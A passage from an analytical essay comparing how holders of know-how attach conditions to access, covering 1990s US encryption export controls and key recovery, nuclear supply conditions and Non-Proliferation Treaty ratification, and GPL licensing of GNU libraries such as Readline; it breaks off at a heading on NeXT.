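The number of foreign products had thus fallen by almost a third since 1999, although strong encryption had become far easier to get. Schneier and colleagues think fewer products were needed once people could download the same one anywhere. A count of products is therefore a poor measure of availability. The later survey also cannot show how foreigners responded to the strictest controls, which had been gone for 16 years by 2016.

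Individual companies are better evidence. Brokat, a German firm founded in 1994, sold banks stronger encryption than the export versions of American browsers offered. By 1998 it had half the European internet banking market, according to the advisory group, and encryption brought in at most a tenth of its revenue. Baltimore Technologies sold a program that took traffic from a browser limited to 40 bits and sent it on with 128-bit encryption, so customers could keep the American browser and replace only the encryption that the United States had weakened.

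Some American companies arranged for foreign partners to add encryption to their products, which was legally risky but not in itself unlawful. The advisory group concluded that the export controls had in this way built up cryptographic skills in Germany, Switzerland, Canada, Russia and Israel.

### From SSLeay to OpenSSL

Netscape had published the design of SSL, its system for encrypting web traffic, so that other companies would adopt it. In 1995 Eric Young, a programmer in Australia, wrote a free version with full-strength encryption, called SSLeay. Tim Hudson, another Australian, helped fit it into other programs. The ciphers SSL used were already public too. RC4, the one Netscape used most, had been a trade secret of the American company RSA Data Security until someone posted its code anonymously in 1994.

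Within about a year of Netscape's first secure browser, anyone outside the United States could run a web server with strong encryption for free. Young's task was much easier than rediscovering GCHQ's or IBM's secrets had been for outsiders, because with some skill and time he could work from a published design.

RSA responded by hiring Young and Hudson and opening an office in Australia, where it could develop strong encryption for foreign customers without an American licence. The two stopped work on SSLeay, and in December 1998 a group of volunteers, several of them in Europe, took over the code and renamed it OpenSSL. By 2014 most of the world's websites ran on server software that used it. Schneier and colleagues still list OpenSSL as Australian, although developers in several countries maintained it by then, so a product's country can be as hard to determine as its number of users.

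### How did the controls end?

On September 16, 1998, Vice President Al Gore announced that companies could export 56-bit products without promising to develop key recovery. Banks, insurers, health organisations and online merchants in many countries could buy stronger products. The rule that put this into effect on December 31 also dropped the requirement to name a recovery agent. The Electronic Frontier Foundation had broken a 56-bit key two months before the announcement, so permission to export 56-bit products had already lost much of its value when the government dropped the condition.

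The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* records that a bill to encourage the strongest encryption went through five committees in Congress in 1999, despite the administration's opposition. That September, the administration announced that it would allow exports of encryption with keys of any length, with some exceptions, without requiring key recovery. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) put this policy into force in January 2000. The *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) explains that the government kept the right to review products before sale, required some reporting afterwards, and still required licences for sales of strong encryption to foreign governments.

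The weak versions survived much longer than the rules that required them. When a browser connects to a website, the two agree on which cipher to use. In the 1990s, programmers included "export-grade" options so that American servers could talk to foreign browsers, and many servers still accepted them in 2015. That March, researchers disclosed an attack called FREAK. An attacker who could intercept the connection altered the browser's opening message so that it asked for export-grade encryption. The server replied with a 512-bit RSA key, the longest the old rules had allowed, and some browsers accepted it even though they had not asked for it. The attacker could then factor the key in about seven hours with roughly $100 of rented computing power. Because many servers kept the same key for a long time, factoring it once could expose many connections.

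About a third of web servers with browser-trusted certificates still offered these keys. OpenSSL was one of the programs with the flaw, because it had included export-grade options to work with American software. Two months later, a second attack, Logjam, exploited another type of export-grade key. The controls were meant to weaken foreigners' security, but 15 years after they were relaxed, they were endangering Americans too.

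### Did the controls work as a delay?

The controls' defenders could reply that key recovery was only part of the aim. If they were also meant to slow the spread of strong encryption, the existence of 805 foreign products doesn't show that the controls failed. Most people used whatever encryption came with their browser or operating system, and American companies made most of those.

There is good evidence that the export controls delayed the spread of encryption. A 1996 government study, summarised by Hoffman and colleagues, found that American software still dominated world markets and that the controls might have discouraged companies from improving the security of general-purpose software. Critics took the discouragement as an admission of harm, but an intelligence agency would have seen it as success. Even the National Research Council's committee, which wanted the government to promote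 encryption, accepted that the policy could cause delay, objecting in a statement circulated by Gillogly (1996) that it "can at most delay encryption's spread".

How long the delay lasted is harder to establish. In late 2015, long after the controls were relaxed, only about 40 percent of the pages loaded in Firefox were encrypted. By then something other than export law must have been holding encryption back, such as the cost and trouble of setting it up. The advisory group had predicted in 1998 that many users would not bother with serious security until a major incident forced them to, so the controls may have caused only part of the delay even in the 1990s. They probably kept strong encryption out of many ordinary products for several years, but not from anyone determined to have it.

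Delay also weakened the key recovery offer. The longer foreign customers had to use 40-bit software, the more reason companies like Brokat had to sell them something better. Customers who had already bought a better product did not need a stronger American one with conditions attached.

### Asking researchers to hold back

The NSA had earlier simply asked for cooperation. Until the 1970s, knowledge of cryptography was largely confined to the agency, according to the National Research Council. When academics began to publish on the subject, the NSA's director, Bobby Inman, warned that their work could harm national security. In 1981, a study group convened by the American Council on Education recommended a voluntary scheme in which researchers would send their papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask for changes or for material to be withheld, but researchers could refuse.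 One member of the group, the computer scientist George Davida, dissented.

The scheme offered researchers very little. By cooperating, they might avoid doing accidental harm and head off a law that made review compulsory. But the NSA did not promise them access to its own, more advanced knowledge, which they would most have liked. It asked for little more than a short wait, though, so a researcher well disposed towards the agency had no strong reason to refuse.

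A case from 1989 shows both the strength and the weakness of such a request. Ralph Merkle, one of the inventors of public-key cryptography, had designed two new ciphers at Xerox, and the company submitted his paper for review. The NSA asked Xerox not to publish it. Xerox, which had large government contracts to lose, agreed. But one of the paper's reviewers had passed a copy to the activist John Gilmore, who had no such stake and posted it on the internet. The ciphers appeared at a conference the following year.

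### Why did the key recovery offer fail?

One explanation is that customers could get encryption elsewhere, and another is that they disliked key recovery. The two are easy to confuse, and they have different implications because a holder of know-how can do little about rival suppliers but can always change its terms.

Americans could buy encryption of any strength at home, with or without key recovery, so neither export rules nor a shortage of alternatives influenced their choice. Businesses chose recovery for stored data but saw little use for it in communications. The alliance's members dropped telephone recovery for the same reason. Customers would therefore have resisted the government's version even if there had been no foreign encryption software.

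Foreign customers' dislike of key recovery was decisive because they had other suppliers. From the start of 1997, an American company could export encryption of any strength if it included key recovery. If the only alternative had been a 40-bit product, many foreign banks would probably have accepted key recovery. But Brokat and Baltimore sold strong encryption without it, and SSLeay was free. Because replacing the American product cost so little, customers would accept only minor conditions, not secret access by a foreign government.

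The offer also gave exporters a bigger market while leaving their customers with the risk that someone would misuse the keys. A company could sign up in good faith and still be unable to deliver, because it could not make its customers want the product. This is why many companies accepted the offer but little came of it. If the government had asked only for recovery of stored data, with the customer holding the spare key, it would have been asking for something businesses were already buying. But it would have gained far less, since a suspect who held the only spare key would know that the police had come for it.

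## Did conditions on nuclear help bring states under safeguards?

Conditions on nuclear help brought some states under safeguards. Italy, South Korea and Japan joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975 and 1976, partly because they feared that their suppliers would otherwise withhold uranium, reactors or loans. India and Argentina faced similar pressure and refused to join. A country that had committed to imported reactors for its electricity had fewer alternative suppliers than a foreign bank, which could easily replace weak American encryption with a German product. Nuclear suppliers got their way mostly by withholding fuel, equipment and money. Withholding know-how gave them less leverage, because a country that badly wanted it could usually develop it eventually.

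### From secrecy to an offer

The United States began by withholding its nuclear know-how. It had formed a close atomic partnership with Britain in 1943, as Baylis recounts in *The UK and the Origins of Non-Proliferation Treaty*. The McMahon Act of 1946 ended that partnership by forbidding Americans to share nuclear secrets with any foreign country, even allies. The same year, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put nuclear fuel production under international ownership or control. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, and by 1952 both the Soviet Union and Britain had tested their own bombs.

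In December 1953 President Eisenhower announced Atoms for Peace, under which the United States would help other countries with civilian nuclear work if they accepted safeguards. Congress changed the law in 1954 to allow this, and the IAEA opened in 1957 to promote and inspect peaceful uses of nuclear energy. According to *Cooperative Oversight of Dangerous Technologies*, safeguards have been an indispensable condition of nuclear trade ever since.

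The early terms were loose, however. In *H-Diplo/ISSF Forum, No. 8* (Gavin, Gheorghe and colleagues, 2015), a review of historical articles on how the rules arose, the political scientist Nicholas Miller finds it puzzling that the superpowers didn't set strict rules in the 1950s, when their lead was greatest. Instead, they spread nuclear technology to client states and sometimes helped allies towards weapons. They tightened the rules only after the shocks of China's test in 1964 and India's in 1974, by which time their lead was shrinking and they could demand less.

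### How does a supply agreement with safeguards work?

Once a recipient has signed a cooperation agreement and accepted IAEA inspections, the reactor's operator keeps accounts of its nuclear material, as a bank does of its cash, and inspectors check them. The quantity they look for is

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

Inspectors can easily account for the fuel at an ordinary power station because it comes in large assemblies that they can count. Cameras and seals show whether anyone has moved the assemblies between visits. A reprocessing plant, which dissolves spent fuel to extract plutonium, is much harder to check. Suppose a plant starts the year with 200 kg of plutonium, receives 1,000 kg and ships 950 kg. It should have 250 kg left, so if inspectors measure 244 kg, 6 kg are missing. The IAEA treats 8 kg as roughly what a country would need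 for a first bomb. If the measurements are off by 1 percent of what passes through the plant, the error is 10 kg. The missing 6 kg may therefore be only measurement error, and inspectors might not notice the theft of enough plutonium for a bomb. This is one reason suppliers would rather not sell reprocessing plants.

The scope of inspections also matters. Most early agreements covered only what the supplier had delivered, so a country could run an inspected reactor and build an uninspected copy of it. Article III of the treaty requires safeguards on all of its members' peaceful nuclear material. It also requires members to demand safeguards on what they export, but it lets them sell to countries outside the treaty. A country could therefore hope to stay out and still buy reactors.

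After a reactor is delivered, the supplier's leverage depends largely on fuel. A typical power reactor needs fresh fuel every year or two, and most designs use enriched uranium. In the early 1970s, Western countries bought almost all of their enriched uranium from the United States. Canada's CANDU reactors run on natural uranium, which is easier to find, so a country that chose them would need less from foreign suppliers later on.

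India showed that a country could use nuclear aid given on loose terms to make a nuclear explosive. Canada had given it a research reactor, and the United States had sold it heavy water to run the reactor. Both required a promise of peaceful use but no inspections. India made plutonium in the reactor, exploded it in May 1974, and called the explosion peaceful.

### Did the treaty's authors intend a bargain?

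Diplomats commonly describe the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a grand bargain, in which states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them in return for civilian nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Fighting Proliferation*, these states had to get something back because they were giving up something that might be in their security interest. *The IAEA Solution* uses the treaty as its real-world example of sharing in return for restraint, and credits civilian assistance with helping to persuade Egypt and Ukraine to accept restraint.

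Dane Swango, in an article reviewed by Gavin and colleagues, disputes this account of the treaty's origins. He argues that the United States promised little more in Article IV than it was already doing, and that it went on deciding whom to help according to its wider interests. It also had no plan, he adds, to deny help to countries that stayed out of the treaty. Jane Vaynman, another of the reviewers, expands on a further weakness that Swango noticed. Access to technology appealed mainly to countries that had none, but the United States was worried about countries already advanced enough to build a bomb.

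American policy in the treaty's first years supports Swango, since the United States was hardly making a conditional offer. In 1969 President Nixon ruled out "arm twisting" of other countries over ratification, and his government formally dissociated itself from any plan to press them.

*Supply to Deny* (Gibbons 2019) reaches a more favourable conclusion about nuclear assistance, though much of the disagreement is about timing. Gibbons argues that most major suppliers began to insist on nonproliferation commitments after India's 1974 test, and that the prospect of obtaining technology then persuaded several states to make them. Suppliers could therefore have turned the treaty into a bargain after 1974 even if its drafters did not intend one in 1968.

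### Three countries that joined after India's test

The best evidence that these conditions helped comes from *The smiling Buddha effect* (O'Mahoney, 2020), a study of declassified telegrams and minutes about Italy, Japan and South Korea. All three had signed the treaty but not ratified it. India's test at first made ratification less likely in Italy and Japan, because opponents could now argue that the treaty wasn't working.

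Italy was trying to recover from the 1973 oil embargo by building nuclear power stations, and the head of its state electricity company had asked President Ford to help finance four of them. In January 1975 Fred Ikle, who ran the American arms control agency, warned an Italian diplomat that credit and nuclear cooperation might suffer if Italy stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Canada was more direct when Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau visited Rome in March, and said it would consider Italy's request for uranium only after Italy ratified the treaty.

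Italy tried to get the safeguards its uranium suppliers required without joining the treaty. A new agreement between the IAEA and Euratom, the European atomic energy body, would provide those safeguards, but only to treaty members. Italy asked for a waiver, the other parties refused, and Italy ratified the treaty on May 2. Prime Minister Aldo Moro explained that the suppliers had made ratification a condition. He had some reason to blame foreigners for a decision that senior Italian diplomats disliked. The waiver request is stronger evidence of the suppliers' influence, since Italy would have had little reason to ask unless it feared for its fuel supply.

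Japan wanted to know whether members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty would get anything that outsiders wouldn't. In June 1974 the United States damaged its case for joining by announcing nuclear deals with Egypt and Israel, neither of which belonged to the treaty. Japanese opponents of ratification pointed out that countries could evidently buy American fuel without joining. Washington then demanded inspection of every nuclear facility in both countries. Israel backed away and the Egyptian deal stalled. By early 1976 Japanese industrialists were convinced that their future supplies depended on ratification, and Japan ratified the treaty that June.

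Japan's decision is weaker evidence than Italy's because the American position on Japanese ratification had also changed. In 1972 Nixon privately encouraged Prime Minister Eisaku Sato to take his time over the treaty, so that China would worry about a Japanese bomb, and Henry Kissinger later assured Sato that this was still American policy. This became known in Tokyo, where opponents of the treaty argued that the United States didn't really want Japan to ratify. Kissinger and Ford had to persuade the Japanese that it did. The treaty's supporters in Japan therefore gained two arguments in the same two years, American support and fear for the fuel supply, and the documents can't show whether the fear would have been enough alone.

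In South Korea, the pressure came first from Canada, which on January 6, 1975 made the sale of a CANDU reactor conditional on ratification of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Korean ministers agreed on January 23 to recommend acceptance. By February 26, a Canadian diplomat in Seoul had heard in confidence that President Park Chung Hee had decided to ratify, and South Korea did so in April. A US senator moved to hold up a loan for another Korean reactor on March 7, after Park's reported decision, though many scholars had credited pressure from Congress for the ratification.

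Canada made the clearest threats, although it had no nuclear weapons and was not a superpower. It could afford to lose a reactor sale, whereas O'Mahoney suggests that the United States held back because a quarrel could spoil any of its many other dealings with its allies. The European Union had a similar difficulty in the Kyoto simulation, where it would have lost by shutting out the United States.

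All three countries eventually agreed, so studying them can't show how often the same threat fails. Canada was also selling a reactor to Argentina, which accepted tighter inspection of that reactor but stayed out of the treaty. When Argentina wanted another reactor in 1979, Canada insisted on safeguards for all of Argentina's nuclear work. Argentina instead bought a more expensive reactor from West Germany, which didn't set that condition.

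### South Korea and Taiwan give up reprocessing

South Korea kept working on a bomb after it joined the treaty. Park had been taking steps towards nuclear weapons since 1970, as the United States withdrew from Vietnam and the wider region, and in late 1973 he adopted a $2 billion plan to be able to build them within a decade. His government arranged to buy a reprocessing plant from France. Washington opposed the purchase, threatened to withhold loans and equipment for Korea's power reactors, and warned Park that the alliance was at risk. South Korea gave up the French plant in early 1976 and cancelled the weapons programme that December. O'Mahoney cites research that attributes the cancellation both to American threats and to the programme's lack of technical progress.

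Taiwan ratified the treaty in 1970 but still pursued the means to make plutonium. It had a research reactor from Canada, of the same type India had used, and its scientists were working on reprocessing. In 1976 and 1977 the United States threatened to end nuclear cooperation, and Taiwan promised to stop. In 1988, after a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist defected with evidence that work had resumed, the United States made Taiwan shut the reactor down. Taiwan had little choice, because in the mid-1980s it got about half its electricity from American-supplied nuclear power stations, and it relied on American arms to deter China.

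These two cases are the strongest evidence that a holder of know-how can make an outsider give up a line of work, which is a much bigger demand than admitting inspectors. But both governments first promised restraint and then kept working in secret. They stopped when the United States discovered the work and threatened to cut off something they couldn't replace.

In *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making*, Cleary concludes from several cases that the United States must put other goals at risk to convince a country that their whole relationship is at stake, and that US policymakers have often been unwilling to do so.

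### Why did Britain and India hold out?

Britain decided to build its own bomb in January 1947, a few months after the United States passed the McMahon Act, which denied it nuclear know-how. In 1949 American officials proposed to make bombs available to Britain if it curtailed its own programme, which would have given it weapons sooner. Britain's military chiefs objected that a first-class power shouldn't depend on another country for them, and suggested a more limited cutback instead. Then Klaus Fuchs confessed to spying for the Soviet Union, and the Americans dropped the idea.

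Britain tested an atomic bomb in 1952 and a successful hydrogen bomb in 1957. Congress amended the McMahon Act in 1958 to allow the sharing of weapons information with allies that had made "substantial progress" on their own, and the United States and Britain signed an agreement that July. A rule of this kind avoids spreading the technique to newcomers, but it also rewards an ally for developing what secrecy was supposed to keep from it. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 also helped bring about the agreement, because it made Washington keener to pool scientific effort with its allies.

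India stayed out of the treaty mainly for security reasons. According to *The Impulse towards a Safer World*, a collection of declassified documents from the National Security Archive, Prime Minister Indira Gandhi opposed the treaty because India had China and Pakistan as neighbors and wanted to keep the option of building a bomb. Offers of civilian nuclear technology were unlikely to outweigh those concerns.

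When Canada cut off nuclear cooperation after the 1974 test, India was still building the second of two Canadian-designed power reactors. It finished the reactor itself, several years late, and then built more of the same type. Indian engineers could do this because they had already learned a lot from the Canadians and had an existing plant to copy. A holder that cuts off a half-trained outsider has already given away much of its leverage. The United States also stopped supplying enriched uranium for an older American-built station, and France took over the contract in the early 1980s.

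India couldn't make up for a shortage of uranium, though, and by 2007 its reactors were running at little more than half capacity. In September 2008, with strong American backing, the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed to exempt India from the rule that a buyer must put all its nuclear work under safeguards. In return, India agreed to put 14 of its 22 reactors under safeguards and repeated its promise not to test again. It kept its weapons, left the other eight reactors outside safeguards and stayed out of the treaty.

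India waited 34 years and got most of what it wanted. The exemption had as much to do with Washington's wish for a partner against China and the size of the Indian market as with uranium, so a smaller country could not count on the same treatment. But any government deciding whether to refuse the conditions can now cite India as evidence that they may improve.

### Could anyone build a centrifuge?

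The gas centrifuge is the cheapest way to enrich uranium. It is a cylinder that spins uranium gas so fast that the slightly heavier atoms gather at the wall. Each machine separates very little, so a plant links hundreds or thousands of them.

In the 1960s British officials worried that centrifuges would let a technologically weak country enrich uranium secretly "in a garage or cellar", and considered whether the draft treaty needed revising. The Americans preferred to rely on secrecy. Vaynman, reviewing John Krige's history of the dispute in the Gavin and colleagues collection, notes that the United States overestimated both how hard centrifuges were to develop and how far ahead it was. Britain had a smaller lead but worried more about losing it, because it had a better estimate of how soon others could catch up.

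R. Scott Kemp, a physicist and former State Department adviser, studied centrifuge development in 20 countries and sided with Britain. His paper *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) argues that nearly any country, including some developing countries, could have carried out most of the successful approaches without foreign help. If so, export controls on centrifuge technology can at best delay its spread, and governments would do better to focus on reducing countries' desire for weapons.

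Other scholars put much more weight on outside help. According to a Carnegie Endowment summary (2010) of a discussion with the political scientist Matthew Kroenig and the weapons analyst David Albright, countries seeking nuclear weapons rarely develop their programmes alone. Pakistan, Iran, Libya and North Korea all used designs or parts from the network of A. Q. Khan. But they may have accepted help only because it was quicker, so this doesn't show that they needed it. Outside help also isn't always enough. Libya bought centrifuge components and a bomb design but still had no working plant when it gave up its programme in 2003.

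In 1975 West Germany agreed to sell Brazil power reactors together with enrichment and reprocessing plants. The United States objected, and although West Germany never formally cancelled the deal, Brazil didn't get the most sensitive technology. The Brazilian navy then developed its own centrifuges, which the government announced in 1987. Pressure on the supplier had delayed Brazil by roughly a decade. Centrifuges were easier to reinvent than the first atomic bomb partly because a team could start with one small machine in a laboratory and didn't need a new industry until that machine worked. Moving from a prototype to thousands of reliable machines takes much longer, and Kemp's history is stronger evidence about building the prototype than about scaling it up.

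### Does nuclear assistance lead to weapons?

Gibbons wrote *Supply to Deny* partly in reply to statistical studies suggesting that nuclear help does more harm than good. These studies typically treat each country in each year as one observation. They record whether the country had received nuclear assistance and whether it started a weapons programme or got a bomb, then estimate how strongly assistance predicts either outcome after adjusting for factors such as wealth and rivalries.

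| Study | Kind of help | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Fuhrmann, 2009 | Civilian cooperation agreements | Recipients are more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they face security threats |
| Kroenig, 2009 | Sensitive help, such as enrichment plants or bomb designs | Recipients are more likely to acquire weapons |
| Brown and Kaplow, 2014 | Technical projects run by the IAEA | Help related to the nuclear fuel cycle is linked to seeking weapons |

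Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb* (2009) has the most intuitive result, since an enrichment plant is most of what a bomb programme needs. Matthew Fuhrmann's claim is bolder because it extends to ordinary civilian help. He reasons that such help trains scientists and lowers the cost of a later weapons programme, so leaders in a dangerous region are more tempted to start one. Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow's finding is the most awkward for the treaty, because the IAEA provides the help they studied as part of what members expect in return for restraint.

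All three face the objection that a country may seek help because it already wants a bomb. Suppliers also like to help friendly countries with dangerous enemies, and those countries have the most reason to want a bomb. Statistical adjustment can reduce this problem but not remove it, because nobody can observe a government's secret intentions. Also, only ten countries have ever built nuclear weapons, so a result about who acquires them may change if a researcher reclassifies one or two.

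Miller, who took part in the 2015 review, gives a further reason for doubt in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*. A nuclear energy programme makes a country more capable of building a bomb, but it also attracts inspectors and foreign intelligence services, and a country that depends on imported fuel has more to lose from sanctions. Taiwan fits this well, since the power stations that trained its engineers also gave Washington something to threaten. *The IAEA Solution* cites an estimate that about 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, while only nine have them, so ability alone evidently doesn't determine whether a country builds them.

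The studies of harm and Gibbons's cases conflict less directly than they seem to, because assistance could bring many countries into the treaty and also help a few of them towards a bomb. Whether the benefit outweighs the harm depends on how many countries are in each group, and neither side has measured both in the same way.

### Why successful threats are hard to count

In another study, which O'Mahoney discusses, Fuhrmann found that treaty members were no more likely than non-members to receive civilian nuclear help, and by one measure were less likely to sign a cooperation agreement. At face value, this would mean that suppliers did not enforce the condition.

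O'Mahoney answers that a threat that works never has to be carried out. An invented example shows how comparing members with non-members can therefore mislead. Suppose 100 countries have joined the treaty, and the 20 of them that want reactors have all found a supplier. Ten other countries have stayed out, and four of them buy reactors from a supplier that sets no conditions. Then 20 percent of members and 40 percent of non-members receive help, so joining seems to make help less likely. But half of the 20 might have joined only because their supplier would otherwise have turned them away.

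Miller makes the same argument about punishment in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014). Imagine that the United States warns 12 countries that it will impose sanctions if they pursue a bomb. Nine of them depend on American trade or protection, so they drop the idea. The other three depend on neither and carry on even after sanctions are imposed. Someone who looked only at sanctions in force would count three failures and miss the nine successes. Miller finds that the countries that have started weapons programmes since the late 1970s, when American law made sanctions a standing threat, depended little on the United States.

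This argument could also excuse any failure, because someone can always imagine countries that the threat deterred. Some of the nine may never have wanted a bomb. Finding out whether the threat mattered requires documents from inside governments, so O'Mahoney's three cases are worth more than their number suggests. In Italy and South Korea, at least, officials privately discussed before deciding what they would lose.

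### Know-how, fuel, money or protection?

| Country | What suppliers withheld or threatened to withhold | Main alternative | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Bomb know-how | Its own scientists, some of whom had worked on the American bomb | Own bomb in 1952, renewed cooperation in 1958 |
| Italy | Uranium and credit | None soon enough | Joined the treaty in 1975 |
| South Korea | Reactors, then loans and protection | French reprocessing plant, until Washington objected | Joined in 1975, ended its weapons programme in 1976 |
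| Japan | Enriched uranium and equipment | None soon enough | Joined in 1976 |
| Taiwan | Fuel, cooperation and, by implication, protection | Hardly any | Gave up reprocessing in 1977, closed its reactor in 1988 |
| Argentina | A second Canadian reactor | A German one | Joined in 1995 |
| India | Reactors and fuel | Its own reactors, some French fuel | Never joined, obtained an exemption in 2008 |

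Of these cases, only Britain's involved withholding pure know-how, and Britain developed it within six years. The suppliers that succeeded withheld things that a country uses up or has to keep paying for. Even Japan, which had first-rate engineers and some interest in enrichment and reprocessing technology, worried most about continued fuel supply.

The effect of nuclear supply is harder to separate from that of protection, because the United States provided both. Canada, however, didn't guarantee South Korea's security, so its threat concerned only reactors, and Seoul still ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty. One historian cited by O'Mahoney believes the Korean government suspected that American concerns lay behind the Canadian letter, so the alliance with the United States may also have influenced the decision. South Korea made the bigger concession, giving up its weapons programme,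 only after the United States had put American protection in doubt as well.

Gibbons's later work, *Slow but Successful US Promotion of the NPT* (2022), supports a similar conclusion. It examines how Japan, Indonesia, Egypt and Cuba came to join the treaty and treats American diplomacy as decisive. Economic interests may help explain parts of the Japanese and Egyptian cases, and security also played a part in others. On this account, nuclear technology is one of several tools for bringing states into the treaty.

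Argentina joined for different reasons again. It had secretly built its own enrichment plant, which it revealed in 1983. Over the following decade, Argentina and Brazil, long rivals, agreed to open their nuclear facilities to each other, outside the treaty and largely without American involvement. Both countries came under safeguards through this reconciliation, after suppliers' conditions had failed for years to bring them in.

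### When other suppliers ask for less

Competition weakened the suppliers' terms from the start. France and West Germany entered the reactor market in the 1970s and offered sensitive technology and looser safeguards to win orders. Kroenig argues, in an analysis published by the Cato Institute, that superpowers are best at restraining suppliers that rely on them for security. The case of South Korea's French plant fits this view, since Washington did get France to give up such exports. But Miller points out in the 2015 review that France and West Germany offered the technology mainly for commercial reasons while under American protection, and that American policy was itself lax until 1974.

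Egypt shows that conditions on nuclear technology lose force when buyers have more suppliers to choose from. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1981, partly to get Western reactors. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Hegemon's Tool Kit*, a review of a book by Gibbons, the United States later tried and failed to persuade Egypt to accept the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors stronger powers. By then Egypt could turn to Russia, which is now building Egypt's first nuclear power station. The Carnegie Endowment concludes that threats against allies are no longer believable because carrying them out would do too much damage, and that the United States should instead win their cooperation with military, political and economic help. That would concede that nuclear technology alone is no longer a strong enough incentive.

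The nuclear agreement between the United States and Saudi Arabia is the latest test. In 2009 the United Arab Emirates promised the United States not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, and some in Washington hoped to make this the standard for the region. Saudi Arabia refused to make the same promise through years of talks under Trump and Biden, as de Guzman (2026) recounts in *U.S. Reaches Landmark Nuclear Deal With Saudi Arabia*. Meanwhile, Russia, China, South Korea and France all showed interest in selling reactors to Saudi Arabia.

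The agreement that the United States and Saudi Arabia signed in July 2026 lasts 30 years and could allow enrichment in Saudi Arabia. The two countries will first spend two years studying whether enrichment there would make commercial sense, according to AGSI. The Straits Times' *US, Saudi sign civil nuclear power deal* (2026) reports that some Democrats in Congress fear a regional arms race. The United States expects large contracts and more influence over the Saudi programme than it would have if someone else built it.

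Competition is only one possible reason the Saudi terms are weaker than the Emirati ones. Saudi Arabia also had more cause to hold out. In 2018 its crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, said that if Iran built a nuclear bomb, his country would follow as soon as possible. A government that thinks this way will demand a lot in return for giving up enrichment. Trump has also wanted Saudi help on other matters, above all relations with Israel. A holder that wants several things from the same outsider may accept weaker safeguards to get the others.

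Conditions written into law have proved less binding than they look. A defence act for 2020 restricts the government from submitting an agreement's required proliferation assessment to Congress when the country has not adopted the Additional Protocol. The administration submitted the Saudi agreement and its assessment anyway. Parks (2026), in *Trump pushes Saudi Arabia nuclear deal through to Congress*, reported in August that the foreign affairs committees would have 90 days to review the agreement once they returned from recess. It can take effect unless Congress votes to stop it, and as of early December such a vote looked unlikely. But Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, and the new Congress could still obstruct the deal through legislation, oversight and budgets. Saudi Arabia would then have to decide whether to wait, accept stricter terms or buy from someone else.

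## What do restrictive software licences show about joining and rebuilding?

Programmers who turn down a software licence can sometimes replace the software within weeks, whereas a country that turns down a supplier's terms may need decades to build its own reactors. With software, it therefore soon becomes clear whether people will accept the terms or rebuild. Bruno Haible, who wrote a version of the programming language Lisp, and NeXT, Steve Jobs's computer company, both accepted a restrictive licence to use code they wanted. Apple later paid for a replacement for some of that code. The developers of Linux replaced a different tool in days after losing free access to it.

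Richard Stallman launched the GNU Project in the 1980s to create an operating system out of free software, which anyone may run, study, change and share. To stop companies from turning this software into closed products, he wrote the GNU General Public License (GPL). Anyone may use and change GPL code and keep the result private. But anyone who distributes a program that incorporates the code must release the whole program under the GPL and supply its source code, the form that programmers read and edit.

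The GPL is a form of conditional access, since a company can build on the code if it opens its own program. Anyone can read the code and write another program that does the same thing, because copyright protects the code and not the ideas in it. The copyright holder withholds only permission, as the American government did with encryption exports.

### Which code gives a holder leverage?

A library is ready-made code that other programs use. The GNU Project's Lesser GPL is a looser licence for libraries, which also lets proprietary programs use them. *Why you shouldn't use the Lesser GPL for your next library*, which Stallman (1999) first circulated under a slightly different title, explains how to choose between the Lesser GPL and the ordinary GPL.

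Stallman used the looser licence for GNU's C library because there were plenty of other C libraries. If it had been under the GPL, proprietary developers would have used another one, which would have been "no problem for them, only for us". He used the GPL for Readline, which lets people edit the commands they type and recall earlier ones, because few other libraries offered this. His rule follows the same logic as the calculation of when to join and when to reinvent, because a holder can't demand more than the outsider would lose by going elsewhere.

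Stallman hoped that a large collection of such libraries would persuade universities, and even some companies, to make their programs free. His essay offers little evidence, mentioning only "at least one" program that was made free so that it could use Readline. Kidd, in *Why you might want to use the Library GPL for your next library*, objected that the strict licence also shuts out allies, because some free programs can't use GPL libraries. He added that American law probably lets proprietary programs use GPL libraries anyway.

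### How did CLISP come to adopt the GPL?

Haible's program, CLISP, is probably the one Stallman had in mind. DragonFly BSD hosts a file of the two men's letters. In October 1992 Stallman told Haible that he must either put CLISP under the GPL or stop using Readline. Haible replied that he distributed CLISP and Readline as separate parts and left users to combine them, but Stallman insisted.

Haible then wrote a substitute library in an hour, so that CLISP could run without any GNU code. He could do it so quickly because CLISP had worked without Readline for over a year before he adopted Readline that September. The substitute therefore probably gave users the old, plain way of typing commands, without Readline's editing features. It showed that he could do without Readline, but not that he could recreate it in an hour. Stallman still objected because Haible planned to let users add Readline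 themselves, and Stallman argued that if Haible could get away with this, any company could.

On November 6 Haible agreed to release CLISP's source code anyway. He wrote that the success of Linux had shown how fast a program could improve when everyone could read its source, and that he might find more testers and fellow developers. Stallman told him only afterwards that, according to a lawyer, judges would treat a two-part distribution as a "subterfuge". A year later, Haible put more weight on Readline, saying he had adopted the GPL because he wanted the library and didn't want to write it himself. CLISP's FAQ gives the same reason. Haible seems to have considered the GPL because of Readline, and the prospect of outside help made the terms attractive.

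Haible came to defend the GPL. In 1993 he urged Stallman to keep GNU's library for arithmetic with very large numbers under that licence, because the library was hard to write and might bring other programs under the GPL, as Readline had brought his.

Other programmers wrote libedit, a substitute for Readline under a licence that allows proprietary use. In June 2008 Arthur Norman added a note to the file of letters, saying that his own program used Readline and so had to be distributed with its source code. He knew that a freely licensed "editline" would avoid this problem, but hadn't switched. Some users will accept a mildly annoying condition even when a substitute exists, because switching is also a nuisance.

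### Why did NeXT release its Objective-C code?

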